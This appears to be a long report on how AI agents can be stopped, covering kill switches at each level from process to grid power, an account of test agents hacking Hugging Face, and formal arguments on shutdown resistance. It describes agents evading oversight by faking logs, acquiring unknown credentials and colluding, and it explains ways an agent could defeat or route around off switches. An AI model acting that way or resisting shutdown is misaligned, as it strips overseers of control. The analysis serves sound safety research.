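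A heartbeat is much stronger if the timer, the key and the switch that cuts the power are all outside the system they control. The planner then can't keep the robot running by blocking the network, because that would stop the robot. If the planner can produce the heartbeat itself, it can keep the robot running after somebody has pressed the stop button.

A one-way gateway, a key switch and a button wired directly to the motor's power supply work the same way against an intruder as against the planner. The planner would have to use people to bypass them, for instance by adding a step to a routine maintenance order asking a technician to turn the key to "program". The technician would have no obvious reason to refuse, but the alarm that the FBI recommends would at least alert the operators that the switch had moved.

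## Where an AI agent can be stopped, from its software to its power supply

The harness that carries out a model's requests is conventional software. Perez argues that conventional measures will therefore halt it, whatever the model outputs. The harness also needs a model to call, a network, chips, a building and electricity. Someone can cut off any of these, but different companies often control them, and nearly every cut leaves something running.

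In autumn 2026, two American research groups mapped the points at which an AI agent can be stopped. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls these points intervention levels. Each level has an intervention owner, the organisation with technical control of the switch, which may not be the company that developed the AI. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, arranges six responses to an out-of-control system as a ladder: monitoring, voluntary disconnection or revoked credentials, shutdown of the model, shutdown of the facility, compelled network disconnection and, last, cutting the electricity.

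The table below combines the two schemes with the parts of an agent. The times are rough estimates for an owner who already knows which agent to stop and is willing to stop it.

| What is cut | Who can cut it | How fast | What may keep running | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's process | Whoever runs the harness | Seconds | Copies, scheduled jobs, orders already sent | Little, but work may be half done |
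| Its tools | Whoever runs the harness | Seconds | Programs it has already started | Other agents that share the tool |
| Its credentials | The bank, mail service or other account provider | Seconds to hours | Access through other credentials | Programs that share the key |
| The model | The model's provider | Minutes | The harness, ordinary programs, copies of the model elsewhere | Other customers, if the provider withdraws the whole model |
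| The network | The agent's host, cloud provider or carriers | Minutes for one machine, longer for a building | Work inside the isolated part, software placed elsewhere | Everything on the same connection |
| The chips | Whoever issues their licences (proposed) | Up to the length of a licence | Ordinary servers and older chips | Other work on the same chips |
| The building | The data centre's operator | Minutes to hours | Copies in other buildings | Every tenant |
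| Grid electricity | The utility or grid operator | Minutes, once it has legal authority | Everything on backup power | Tenants without backup power |

### Process, tools and credentials

In early 2026, Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure AI agents behave, watched her own agent delete her emails in bulk. According to Fortune (2026), she told it several times to stop, but it carried on until she cut it off. Her instructions reached the model only as more text, whereas ending the process halts the harness, so nothing carries out the model's next request.

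However, if the office ends only the invoice agent's main process, the four copies and the nightly job continue. The main process may also start again. Data centres commonly use supervisor programs that restart any process that ends unexpectedly, and these programs treat a deliberate kill as a crash. To keep the process stopped, the office also has to cancel its job in the supervisor.

Withdrawing a tool is less drastic. The harness can reject all payment requests but still let the model read the mail, so staff can use it to work out which bills it has paid. Perez calls this a soft stop, while a hard stop revokes the agent's identity and authorisations. A soft stop affects only actions that pass through the harness. If the agent has already used a shell to start a separate payment program, that program can keep making payments without the payment tool.

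Revoking the agent's key at the bank would stop the main process, the copies, the nightly job and the separate program together, provided they all use that key. This may not take effect immediately, because many services issue a temporary pass at login and accept it until it expires, even if the key has since been revoked. If passes last an hour and the office revokes the key at a random moment, the current pass has half an hour left on average. Five copies that each send a payment order every five minutes would send another 30 orders in that time. The bank can prevent this by checking every order against a list of revoked keys.

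The office can revoke only the credentials it knows about. Colgan and colleagues report signs that agents in testing have already acquired and used credentials and accounts unknown to their operators. If an agent shares a key with the payroll program, revoking that key also stops salary payments, and a manager who knows this may hesitate to do it. Giving each agent a key that nothing else uses lets the manager stop the agent without interrupting other programs, which leaves less reason to hesitate.

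### The kill function in algorithmic trading

Stock-trading firms had to deal with runaway software long before AI agents existed. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American broker, started using new trading software that its staff had installed on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function, which began sending orders without keeping track of those already filled. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found in 2013 that 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million.

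Knight's staff spent much of that time looking for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which made matters worse by activating the old function there as well. Halting the orders didn't make the firm safe, because it now held about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

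Since 2018, the European Union has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality". Under Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it connects to. It must know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. Its compliance staff must at all times have access to the kill function or be able to reach someone who does. The firm must also review its trading systems and controls every year.

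This kill function can cancel orders already sent, which ending a process doesn't do. It also lets staff act before they understand the fault. But it can't reverse completed trades, and it depends on a fixed list of venues that each accept a cancellation command, which trading firms have and most users of AI agents lack. The office could arrange something similar with its one bank by labelling every order with the agent that sent it. But an agent with a web browser can place orders on thousands of sites, each with its own rules for cancelling.

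### Withdrawing the model

Many agents use a model that runs in its provider's data centre. The provider can block one customer in minutes, which leaves that customer's agents with no model to call. Withdrawing a model from everyone is also quick but has much wider effects. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Perez recounts that Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to an Axios headline he cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Full access returned on 1 July.

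Withdrawing a model does not stop the harness, and many harnesses can switch to another provider's model. The invoice agent's nightly job may not need a model if it is an ordinary program the agent wrote weeks ago.

The provider also can't stop copies that run on other companies' hardware. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented equipment. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but the developer has no control over the adapted agent. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and creates more credentials for itself. It also gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. Revoking credentials fails because nobody has a complete list, and the developer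 has no kill switch for the agent.

### Blocking the network

Staff can isolate a single server from the network in minutes with a firewall, and a cloud provider can do the same to a customer's machine. Isolating a whole building against its operator's wishes takes much longer. Colgan and colleagues point out that authorities would have to reach many private parties, including the carriers and internet exchanges, and that one missed path would defeat the attempt. Suppose six carriers serve the building and each has a 95% chance of disconnecting it within an hour. The chance that all six do so is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, so the agent would still be connected after an hour in roughly one case in four.

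Isolation contains an agent but doesn't halt it. The agent can still damage any machine it can reach, and software it has placed elsewhere may keep running without it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack by AI agents in which the control channel moved between public services on its own. Blocking one address wouldn't have been enough to end the attack.

The most extreme version would be to shut down the internet. Vermeer, the RAND scientist, assessed this option in a 2025 paper and found formidable technical and logistical barriers. A shutdown would severely disrupt essential services, and it probably wouldn't fully work because the internet has so many alternative routes. He also considered disabling electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. Its effect would be highly uncertain, and it could damage critical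 infrastructure and lead to nuclear escalation. However, he told Hall that local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far.

### Off-switches inside the chips

AI models usually run on specialised chips called accelerators. Some researchers want to build the stop into these chips, so it would work even if the data centre's owner refused to cooperate. Nitzberg suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip should need a message from the authorities each minute to keep operating, much as a machine with a wireless emergency stop needs a regular "heartbeat" signal to keep running.

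James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) contains a more detailed design. Each accelerator has thousands of small circuits called security blocks and can operate only with a digital licence. To get a licence, a block generates a random number. The licensing authority signs a licence for that number with its secret key, and the block checks the signature with the matching public key. An old licence can't be reused because the next random number is different.

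Petrie uses thousands of blocks because the chip's owner may try to tamper with it. Someone with laboratory equipment might be able to disable one block, but disabling thousands inside a working chip would be far harder. A second channel in a machine's emergency stop provides similar protection against accidental faults. Both designs are vulnerable to a single failure that affects every copy. If all the blocks accept the same signing key, a thief who steals it can license every chip.

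Choosing the length of a licence involves a trade-off like that of choosing a heartbeat's time-out. Suppose the licensing service works 99.99% of the time, so it is down for about 53 minutes a year, in outages of five minutes each. With one-minute licences, a stop would take effect within a minute, but every chip that depends on the service would halt about ten times a year. With one-hour licences that chips renew well before they expire, the outages wouldn't halt any chips, but a chip with a fresh licence could run for up to an hour after the authority decided to stop it.

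A chip-level stop is also imprecise. The authority can refuse licences for particular chips, but it has to find out which ones the agent is using, and those chips may be running models for hundreds of other customers. The harness and the invoice agent's nightly job run on ordinary processors, which would stay on. Accelerators already in use would also stay on, because Petrie's blocks have to be built in during manufacture, and replacing those accelerators with chips that have off-switches would take years.

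*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches among its controls for data centres, alongside limits on the connections between chips and methods for classifying workloads from outside. Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts hardware controls by how feasible they are for enforcing regulations and for verifying treaties. A control good enough to enforce regulations may be too weak to verify a treaty, because a company that tampers with its chips risks an inspection and a fine, while a government could keep the chips in its own laboratories and spend years defeating the control.

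Kill switches in chips also face commercial objections. Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, responded to two think tanks that wanted new controls on chips to strengthen American export rules. He warned that such switches could be costly for US chipmakers and make their products less competitive. Users at home and abroad might also fear that the US government could unilaterally shut down their computing. Better engineering might reduce the cost, but the fear is harder to remove because the switch must work without the owner's consent to be useful. If foreign buyers respond by choosing chips without a switch, it will cover fewer of the places where an agent could run.

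### The building and its electricity

The operator of a data centre can switch off a rack of servers or the whole building, including the backup generators. This is the most complete stop available at one site. But many data centres rent space to dozens of companies, and an operator who doesn't know which rack the agent is in must either search for it or cut off every tenant. In the ladder from Brown University, this rung fails if the operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised. A court order could overcome a refusal but would take time.

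The last option is to cut the building off from the grid. Colgan and colleagues consider this for a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power quickly in that case, and they describe grid disconnection as "at best a weak backstop". They note that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation.

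Officials would have to find the agent before they could stop it. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and harder to find than those that could have trained it.

Backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Batteries typically take over at once, and diesel generators start soon afterwards. A utility can disconnect a site from the grid but doesn't control the generators inside, so an agent at a site with 48 hours of fuel could keep running for two days, or longer if more fuel is delivered.

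Suddenly cutting power to data centres can also disturb the grid. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia led data centres to switch about 1,500 megawatts of demand to their backup supplies within moments, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. Grid voltage rose, and operators had to lower it. A planned disconnection of one building would be much easier to manage, but shutting off a whole cluster of data centres at once would need preparation.

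The law could also delay a power cutoff. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that US grid rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or for a computing facility that endangers people thousands of miles away. Authorities might eventually get a court order, but the agent could copy itself to another site in the meantime. Sending a one-terabyte model file over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 13 minutes, so even a ruling within a day, which would be remarkably fast, would come far too late. Anyone planning to cut the power should therefore cut the network first.

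Even a successful power cut may stop an agent only temporarily. Unlike a machine halted with the red button, servers often start up automatically when the power returns, and their supervisor programs then restart the interrupted jobs. The agent may resume too, unless somebody has removed it from the list of jobs to restart.

Colgan and colleagues explain why it would be misleading to treat the failures of different levels as independent. On that assumption, four levels that each had a 10% chance of failing would all fail together only once in 10,000 cases. The power cut becomes relevant when the developer is unwilling to act, when it is unable to, when the agent has turned the firm's own credentials and monitoring against it, or when people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable system could cause all four conditions by deceiving or pressuring the people involved,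 which would make it a common cause of failure, like the Triton malware at Petro Rabigh. A simpler common cause exists in many offices, where one administrator's account controls the processes, keys and firewall.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run the model on their own hardware. This removes the provider's switch. If the developer later discovers a danger, it can delete its own copy and ask others to delete theirs, but it can't stop or even count those other copies.

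The effect on the other levels is less direct. The person who runs the agent can still end its process or withdraw its tools, but this doesn't help if that person is the attacker or doesn't know about the problem. Closing a building or cutting its power still stops the copy inside, but somebody has to find that building, and there may be hundreds of others. Chip licences don't work if the model is running on older or unlicensed chips.

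Credentials remain the most reliable point of control as agents gain abilities, because the services that an agent wants to use can revoke them. A bank can revoke a key without knowing which model is sending the payment orders or where it is running. A company can likewise block an agent from its own network without knowing either. Each of these measures protects only one target, so the agent can still try others.

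An agent that depends on a provider's model can move to a new machine in seconds, since its harness and notes may take up only a few megabytes, but the provider can still cut off its access to the model. An agent with its own copy of the weights is slower to move and needs expensive chips, but once it has found them, no provider can switch it off.

Open weights can also help defenders. When Hugging Face analysed the attack on its systems, it first tried leading models from commercial providers. Their safeguards blocked the requests because these contained real attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own servers. If providers had been able to stop every model, that would have given some protection against some attackers, but it would also have left Hugging Face without the model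 it used for its analysis.

### How the Hugging Face intrusion ended

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards so that the test would measure the agents' full abilities. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' conduct for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the findings, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unapproved message board. According to Perez, 700 of them joined the attack.

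The two companies stopped different parts of the activity, and for several days neither knew that they were dealing with the same agents. Hugging Face acted first. Its AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, which took place from 11 to 13 July, and staff removed the attackers' access, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. When the company announced the attack on 16 July, it still didn't know which model was behind it. It could cut off access to its own systems without knowing that, but it had no way to stop the agents themselves.

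Feldgoise and colleagues recommend that whoever orders a shutdown ask where the incident originates, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to verify that it worked. Hugging Face couldn't answer the first question, so it couldn't have told anyone which model to withdraw or which building to disconnect.

OpenAI describes its response in a technical report. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity linked to the hacking test, and staff soon stopped the test runs that were still active. Early the next day, they shut down six workloads and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used to exchange messages. The files they preserved included credentials for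 Hugging Face. When OpenAI asked about these, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Other traces also matched. Attribution took four days from Hugging Face's announcement and nine from the start of the intrusion.

OpenAI then blocked the test from running anywhere in the company and cut outbound network access from that research environment. Stopping the main model behind the attack took longer. By 23 July, staff reported having shut down all workloads of its model family and locked the weights. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version from the same family that had been running with little traffic.

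No one had to disable a chip or cut the power to a building. Still, OpenAI took nine days to find the last running version after identifying its agents as the likely attackers, even though it owned the model, controlled the systems it ran on and had the whole company working on the response. OpenAI says it spent that time finding what was running and connecting the evidence. An outside authority that started with less information would probably need longer.

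OpenAI also had earlier chances to stop the test. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced the activity to the agents, but on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, the company took that service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but it resumed hacking tests two days later. These decisions were harder to make at the time than they look in hindsight, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to do things that look like hacking. Still, stopping would have caused little disruption, as no customers depended on the test. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned" to use a kill switch even where one is trivial to build, because a shutdown disrupts a company's operations and sets it back against competitors. In this case, even a small disruption was apparently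 enough to deter OpenAI from stopping the test.

OpenAI has since changed its rules. It now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a severe alert. It is also developing tools to halt tests across the company by type of agent or task, and to end a test automatically if nobody responds to the alert. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company made this estimate already knowing the details of the attack.

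Together, the two half-hour limits allow an hour between detection and a pause. In July, the agents took nearly 13 hours to get from a single Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of servers, so a pause after an hour would have come soon enough to prevent much of the damage. The Knight Capital disaster lasted only 45 minutes, so a pause after an hour would have come too late.

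## Why a more capable agent may have reason to resist shutdown

MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays chess and other games, does nothing to keep people from switching it off, because it has no information that they could and no way to interfere. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, uses MuZero as an example of a system whose shutdown depends only on what people want. If an agent has information about its off switch, can tamper with it and pursues a goal, its shutdown also depends on that goal. Pursuing a goal here means acting as if it had one, as a chess program acts as if it were trying to win, and doesn't imply feelings.

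A harmless system can become an agent of this kind as it gains abilities and connections. For example, a later version of the invoice agent might know how the office would revoke its key and have enough access to interfere.

### Why many goals favour staying on

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces the basic argument to Stephen Omohundro (2008). Even a system that is indifferent to its own survival has to avoid shutdown if shutdown would keep it from reaching its goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. If the invoice agent's goal is to pay every bill by the end of the month, it has a reason to keep running when an accountant tries to halt it on the 28th, because stopping would leave some bills unpaid.

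The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this in 2012 as instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for so many goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* lists Bostrom's candidates as self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in 2021. Thorstad (2026) explains in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that their argument works by counting. Shutdown leaves an agent in one state forever, while staying on keeps many states within reach. Suppose a patient agent can either shut down or settle in one of four other states, and each of the five states is randomly given a different reward. Shutdown gets the highest reward in one case out of five. If new tools add five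 more states, that falls to one in ten. Counted this way, goals that favour shutdown become rarer as an agent gains options.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for conditions under which an agent would not disable its off switch. In their game, the agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a human decide. The agent tries to do what is best for the human but isn't sure what that is.

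Suppose the invoice agent could pay a large bill early to get a discount. Paying is worth +10 to the office if the bill is genuine and −20 if it is forged. The agent estimates a 60% chance that the bill is genuine, and the accountant can always tell whether it is.

- Acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the accountant lets the good payment through and blocks the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the agent believes, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

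If the agent gets better at spotting forgeries and becomes 99% sure that the bill is genuine, acting yields 9.7 and deferring yields 9.9. The agent still defers, but it gains only 0.2 by doing so, down from 6.

Real accountants make mistakes. If the accountant wrongly blocks 5% of genuine bills and wrongly approves 5% of forgeries, deferring yields 0.99 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.05 × 20 = 9.395, so the agent now does better by paying without asking.

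| Agent's confidence | Acting | Deferring to a perfect human | Deferring to a human who errs 5% of the time | Error rate above which the agent stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 5.3 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 8.45 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.395 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 9.49 | 0.2% |

An unsure agent should defer even to an accountant who is wrong 40% of the time. An agent that is 99.9% confident should stop deferring if the accountant is wrong more than once in 500 times. An agent may therefore stop deferring because it has become more confident, even if the accountant is as competent as before.

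Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for an agent whose belief about an action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to defer = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here, s measures how steeply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and c is the chance that the human overrules the agent's best guess. As the agent learns more, σ² falls and the first term shrinks towards zero. The second term remains as long as the human sometimes overrules a correct guess. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

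An agent that doesn't defer may do no harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. In the invoice example, if 99% of such bills really are genuine, the office gains slightly when the agent doesn't ask. But if the agent is overconfident and only 60% are genuine, the office loses an average of 2 on each payment, while asking would have gained it 5.3. The office most needs to be able to stop the agent when the agent's confidence is misplaced, but the agent can't detect this from its own calculation, which starts from that same confidence.

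### When the agent doubts the answer

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) focuses on such human errors. In its example, an AI assistant is 90% sure that its user would like an expensive hotel. If the assistant asks, her answer might not reflect her real preference, because of a bad connection or because she is lying, perhaps even to herself. If the chance of this is more than about 1.2%, the assistant does better to book without asking.

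Even if the agent hears the accountant's answer before deciding, it may still pay a rejected bill. Suppose the agent was 99% sure that a bill was genuine, and the accountant, who is wrong 5% of the time, rejects it. The chance that the bill is genuine is still (0.99 × 0.05) ÷ (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95), or about 84%. Paying is still worth about 5.2, so an agent that maximises expected value would pay anyway. An agent that was initially 60% sure would become only about 7% sure and would not pay.

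Neth also questions whether agents will always value more information. The mathematics behind the game assumes they maximise expected value and are certain they will update their beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence that could mislead it. And exact updating takes too much computation for large problems, so a realistic agent can't be sure it will always update correctly.

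Neth considers whether a 1% error rate is too pessimistic, but an agent that is confident enough will refuse to defer at any error rate above zero. Neth also considers whether an agent with good reasons for its confidence ought to ignore a mistaken human. That is acceptable only if the agent's starting beliefs are sensible, and giving it sensible beliefs about human preferences is presumably as hard as writing those preferences down, which the game was meant to make unnecessary.

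The most practical reply is that agents might refuse to defer only very rarely. Neth answers that one refusal could be irreversible, and that misleading answers are common enough to make frequent refusals plausible. His argument shows that uncertainty about human preferences doesn't guarantee that an agent will defer, but it doesn't estimate how often an agent would refuse.

### Thornley's theorems

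Thornley doesn't assume that the agent is trying to serve anyone. He looks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The agent shouldn't try to cause the press because an agent that wanted to be shut down might misbehave to make it happen.

In Thornley's first theorem, the agent can leave the shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. Suppose the chance of a press is 30% if the agent does nothing, 10% if it blocks the button and 90% if it invites a press. Thornley proves that an agent that prefers to keep running will reliably block the button, and one that prefers to shut down will reliably invite a press. Even a slight preference is enough, because tampering has no downside for the agent in this setting.

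The theorem makes six assumptions about the agent. Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available. It thinks at least one step ahead. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. It prefers a higher chance of whatever it likes better. Shifting probability between outcomes it likes equally makes no difference to it. It cares about tampering only for its results.

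The theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but Thornley's second theorem shows that such an agent is hard to design. Suppose an agent is tasked with discovering facts and prefers more facts to fewer, in both short and long runs. If each run can produce between zero and five facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent always either prefers one of two outcomes or values them equally, it can value the two runs equally in at most six of these pairs. In the remaining pairs, of which there are at least 30, it prefers one length of run and so has a reason to influence whether the button is pressed.

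Tampering usually takes time and effort, but Thornley's third theorem shows why this deters agents less as they become more patient. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. If somebody is going to press the shutdown button tonight, the agent will give up today's 50 facts to prevent it, provided that this lets it discover 101 tomorrow. A more patient agent, which would wait until tomorrow for only 60 facts, would give up today's 50 for those 60. But an agent without patience is of little use for a long task, because it always takes the quickest gain.

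Training an agent to dislike tampering would remove the last assumption of the first theorem, but Thornley doubts that developers could be confident in the result. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still hide its behaviour, make threats, build a decoy button or create copies that don't respond to the real one. Its dislike of tampering might also be strong enough to prevent tampering in every training situation but too weak when the agent discovers a much larger opportunity. Researchers now study designs that avoid these problems as a separate field.

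### Learning to avoid interruptions

An agent can also learn to avoid being stopped without reasoning about it. Suppose a warehouse robot learns by trial and error and can take either of two routes. The long route earns 10 points, but on half the trips staff halt the robot halfway for safety reasons, and it then earns nothing. The short route earns 6 points, and nobody halts the robot there. Because the long route earns only 5 points on average, the robot may learn to take the short one and so avoid the place where people stop it.

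Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that whether halts change the robot's choice of route depends on its learning method. An on-policy method learns the value of what the robot actually does, including the halts. It assigns the first half of the long route 5 points, so the robot comes to prefer the short one. An off-policy method uses the value of the best action available at the halfway point, which is to continue, even on trips when staff halted the robot. It assigns the first half 10 points, so the robot keeps choosing the long route.

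As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise the result, off-policy methods can learn the best behaviour as if nobody had interfered, provided there are limits on how often interruptions occur. If staff halted a robot halfway through every trip, it would never learn what lay beyond that point.

This removes one cause of resistance, which is the way interruptions affect learning. An agent that already knows about its off switch and can plan around it could still resist. If the off switch is part of the world the agent learns about, and disabling it earns more reward, an off-policy method can learn to disable it.

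### From useful to likely

Gallow accepts that many of the things on Bostrom's list would be useful, but denies that agents will therefore probably pursue them. Being a billionaire would help most people reach their goals, yet few try to become one, because the attempt takes years and usually fails. Whether an agent should resist shutdown likewise depends on what it would have to give up to do so, the risks and the alternatives.

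To test Bostrom's claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires and calculates which choices it would tend to make. He finds that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires unchanged, or allow more choices later, but he finds no general bias towards survival. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option that ends a game or play Russian roulette, and it faces the same choice again each time it survives. The agent is more likely to play, because playing leads to more choices.

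The agent's bias towards keeping its desires is the most relevant to shutdown. Gallow notes that this bias could lead the agent to resist people who wanted to shut it down to change those desires. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even this bias, arguing that once an agent gives up a goal, it no longer has that goal to fail at.

Gallow's results are strong evidence against predicting survival-seeking from intelligence alone, but they apply less to an agent with a known job. Gallow points out that training an agent for a task probably makes it more likely to want to do that task. The invoice agent may therefore have an ordinary goal, paying bills, that it can't pursue after someone shuts it down.

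Thorstad has a different objection to Turner and colleagues' counting. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. Dreamland contains more states than the agent could reach outside it, so by the same count most agents should choose to go there. If a sensible agent would treat Dreamland as much the same as being off, the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour. This is a serious problem for the counting argument, but it doesn't affect arguments that start from a particular goal, such as paying bills.

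### What happens when somebody asks

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions the claim that people couldn't shut down an agent that was about to cause an existential catastrophe, arguing that its supporters haven't established the premises it needs. Agents may have many goals, including respect for people's wishes, and something that helps one goal may harm the others. Most goals would also suffer in a catastrophe. Predicting resistance in such a case would require showing that the agent places almost no weight on human welfare, or that its other goals outweigh human welfare.

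Thorstad also argues that Thornley's first theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. His dog would rather keep something disgusting it picked up on a walk, but drops it when told to. An agent may similarly prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when asked. The request is evidence that continuing may be dangerous. An agent that cares about human wishes also has a reason to obey, so it no longer fits Thornley's assumption that the agent doesn't care about tampering in itself.

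If a request works by changing the agent's beliefs, it faces the same difficulty as in the off-switch game, where the agent that was 99% sure the bill was genuine kept going after the accountant refused. Higher stakes can change the result. If paying a forged bill would cost 2,000 instead of 20, the remaining 16% chance of a forgery would give paying an expected value of about −314, and the agent would stop. Thorstad's argument is therefore stronger for catastrophes than for everyday harm, provided that the agent counts a catastrophe as a very large loss. But a stop guarantee for an office has to cover everyday harm as well.

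Respect for people's wishes can give the agent enough reason to stop. If obeying the accountant is in itself worth 6 to the agent, it stops, because it expects only 5.2 from paying.

Thorstad also criticises a 2023 argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about agents in situations unlike their training. They assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training, so for each goal that favours shutdown, there are equally likely goals that favour staying on. Thorstad replies that learning doesn't work that way. Somebody who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one.

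### What changes as the agent grows

In Thornley's theorems and the off-switch game, an agent's reason to resist shutdown can strengthen as it becomes more confident than its overseers, more patient, and better at finding methods of tampering that its developers didn't anticipate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the more actions an agent can choose from, the more value its users lose by making it wait for approval. They also warn that an agent with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs from those sources and then decide for itself. These results show which way the incentive changes if an agent meets their assumptions, but not whether today's agents meet them or how often a real agent would act on the incentive.

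The critics have shown that resistance doesn't follow from intelligence alone, but this doesn't mean that growth in ability makes agents safer. Gallow addresses one version of the argument from growth, the suggestion that a superintelligent agent would see little downside to acquiring resources and technology. He replies that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so nobody can know the downsides without knowing the agent's desires. That is a good answer about downsides, but by Gallow's own account the chance of success matters too. An agent that is better at planning and hacking is more likely to succeed if it tries to disable its switch, whatever its goal is.

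Thorstad, however, expects that as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations, they will be less likely to learn the wrong goal. A simple agent trained to open chests with keys may end up collecting keys for their own sake, whereas a modern language model can explain why that would be a mistake. He also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give people tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for the right moral reasons. These answers are good evidence that the model understands what people want, but weaker evidence of how an agent would behave when told to stop halfway through a task.

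An agent that has learned to respect its overseers may still disable them if its other rewards are large enough. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) simulates a small world in which a learner, called the child, gets rewards both for its own work and for caring for others, and can disable its supervisor, the mother. The child does so once the reward for care falls below about 82% of the reward for its own work. If the reward for care stays at 5, for example, the child disables the mother once the reward for its own work exceeds about 6.1 per step. To protect the mother, the reward for care would have to grow with the reward for work.

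The same could happen to the invoice agent that values obedience at 6. If its bills become ten times as large, paying one after a refusal would be worth about 52 to it, and it would ignore the accountant unless the value it places on obedience had also grown. Seeing it obey a hundred refusals of small bills would give the office only weak evidence about what it would do with a large one.

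## Designs meant to make agents accept shutdown

An invoice agent that values obedience at a fixed 6 points stops obeying once the bills are large enough. Researchers have proposed several designs meant to make an agent accept shutdown whatever is at stake. They often judge these designs against the requirements for a "corrigible" agent in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015).

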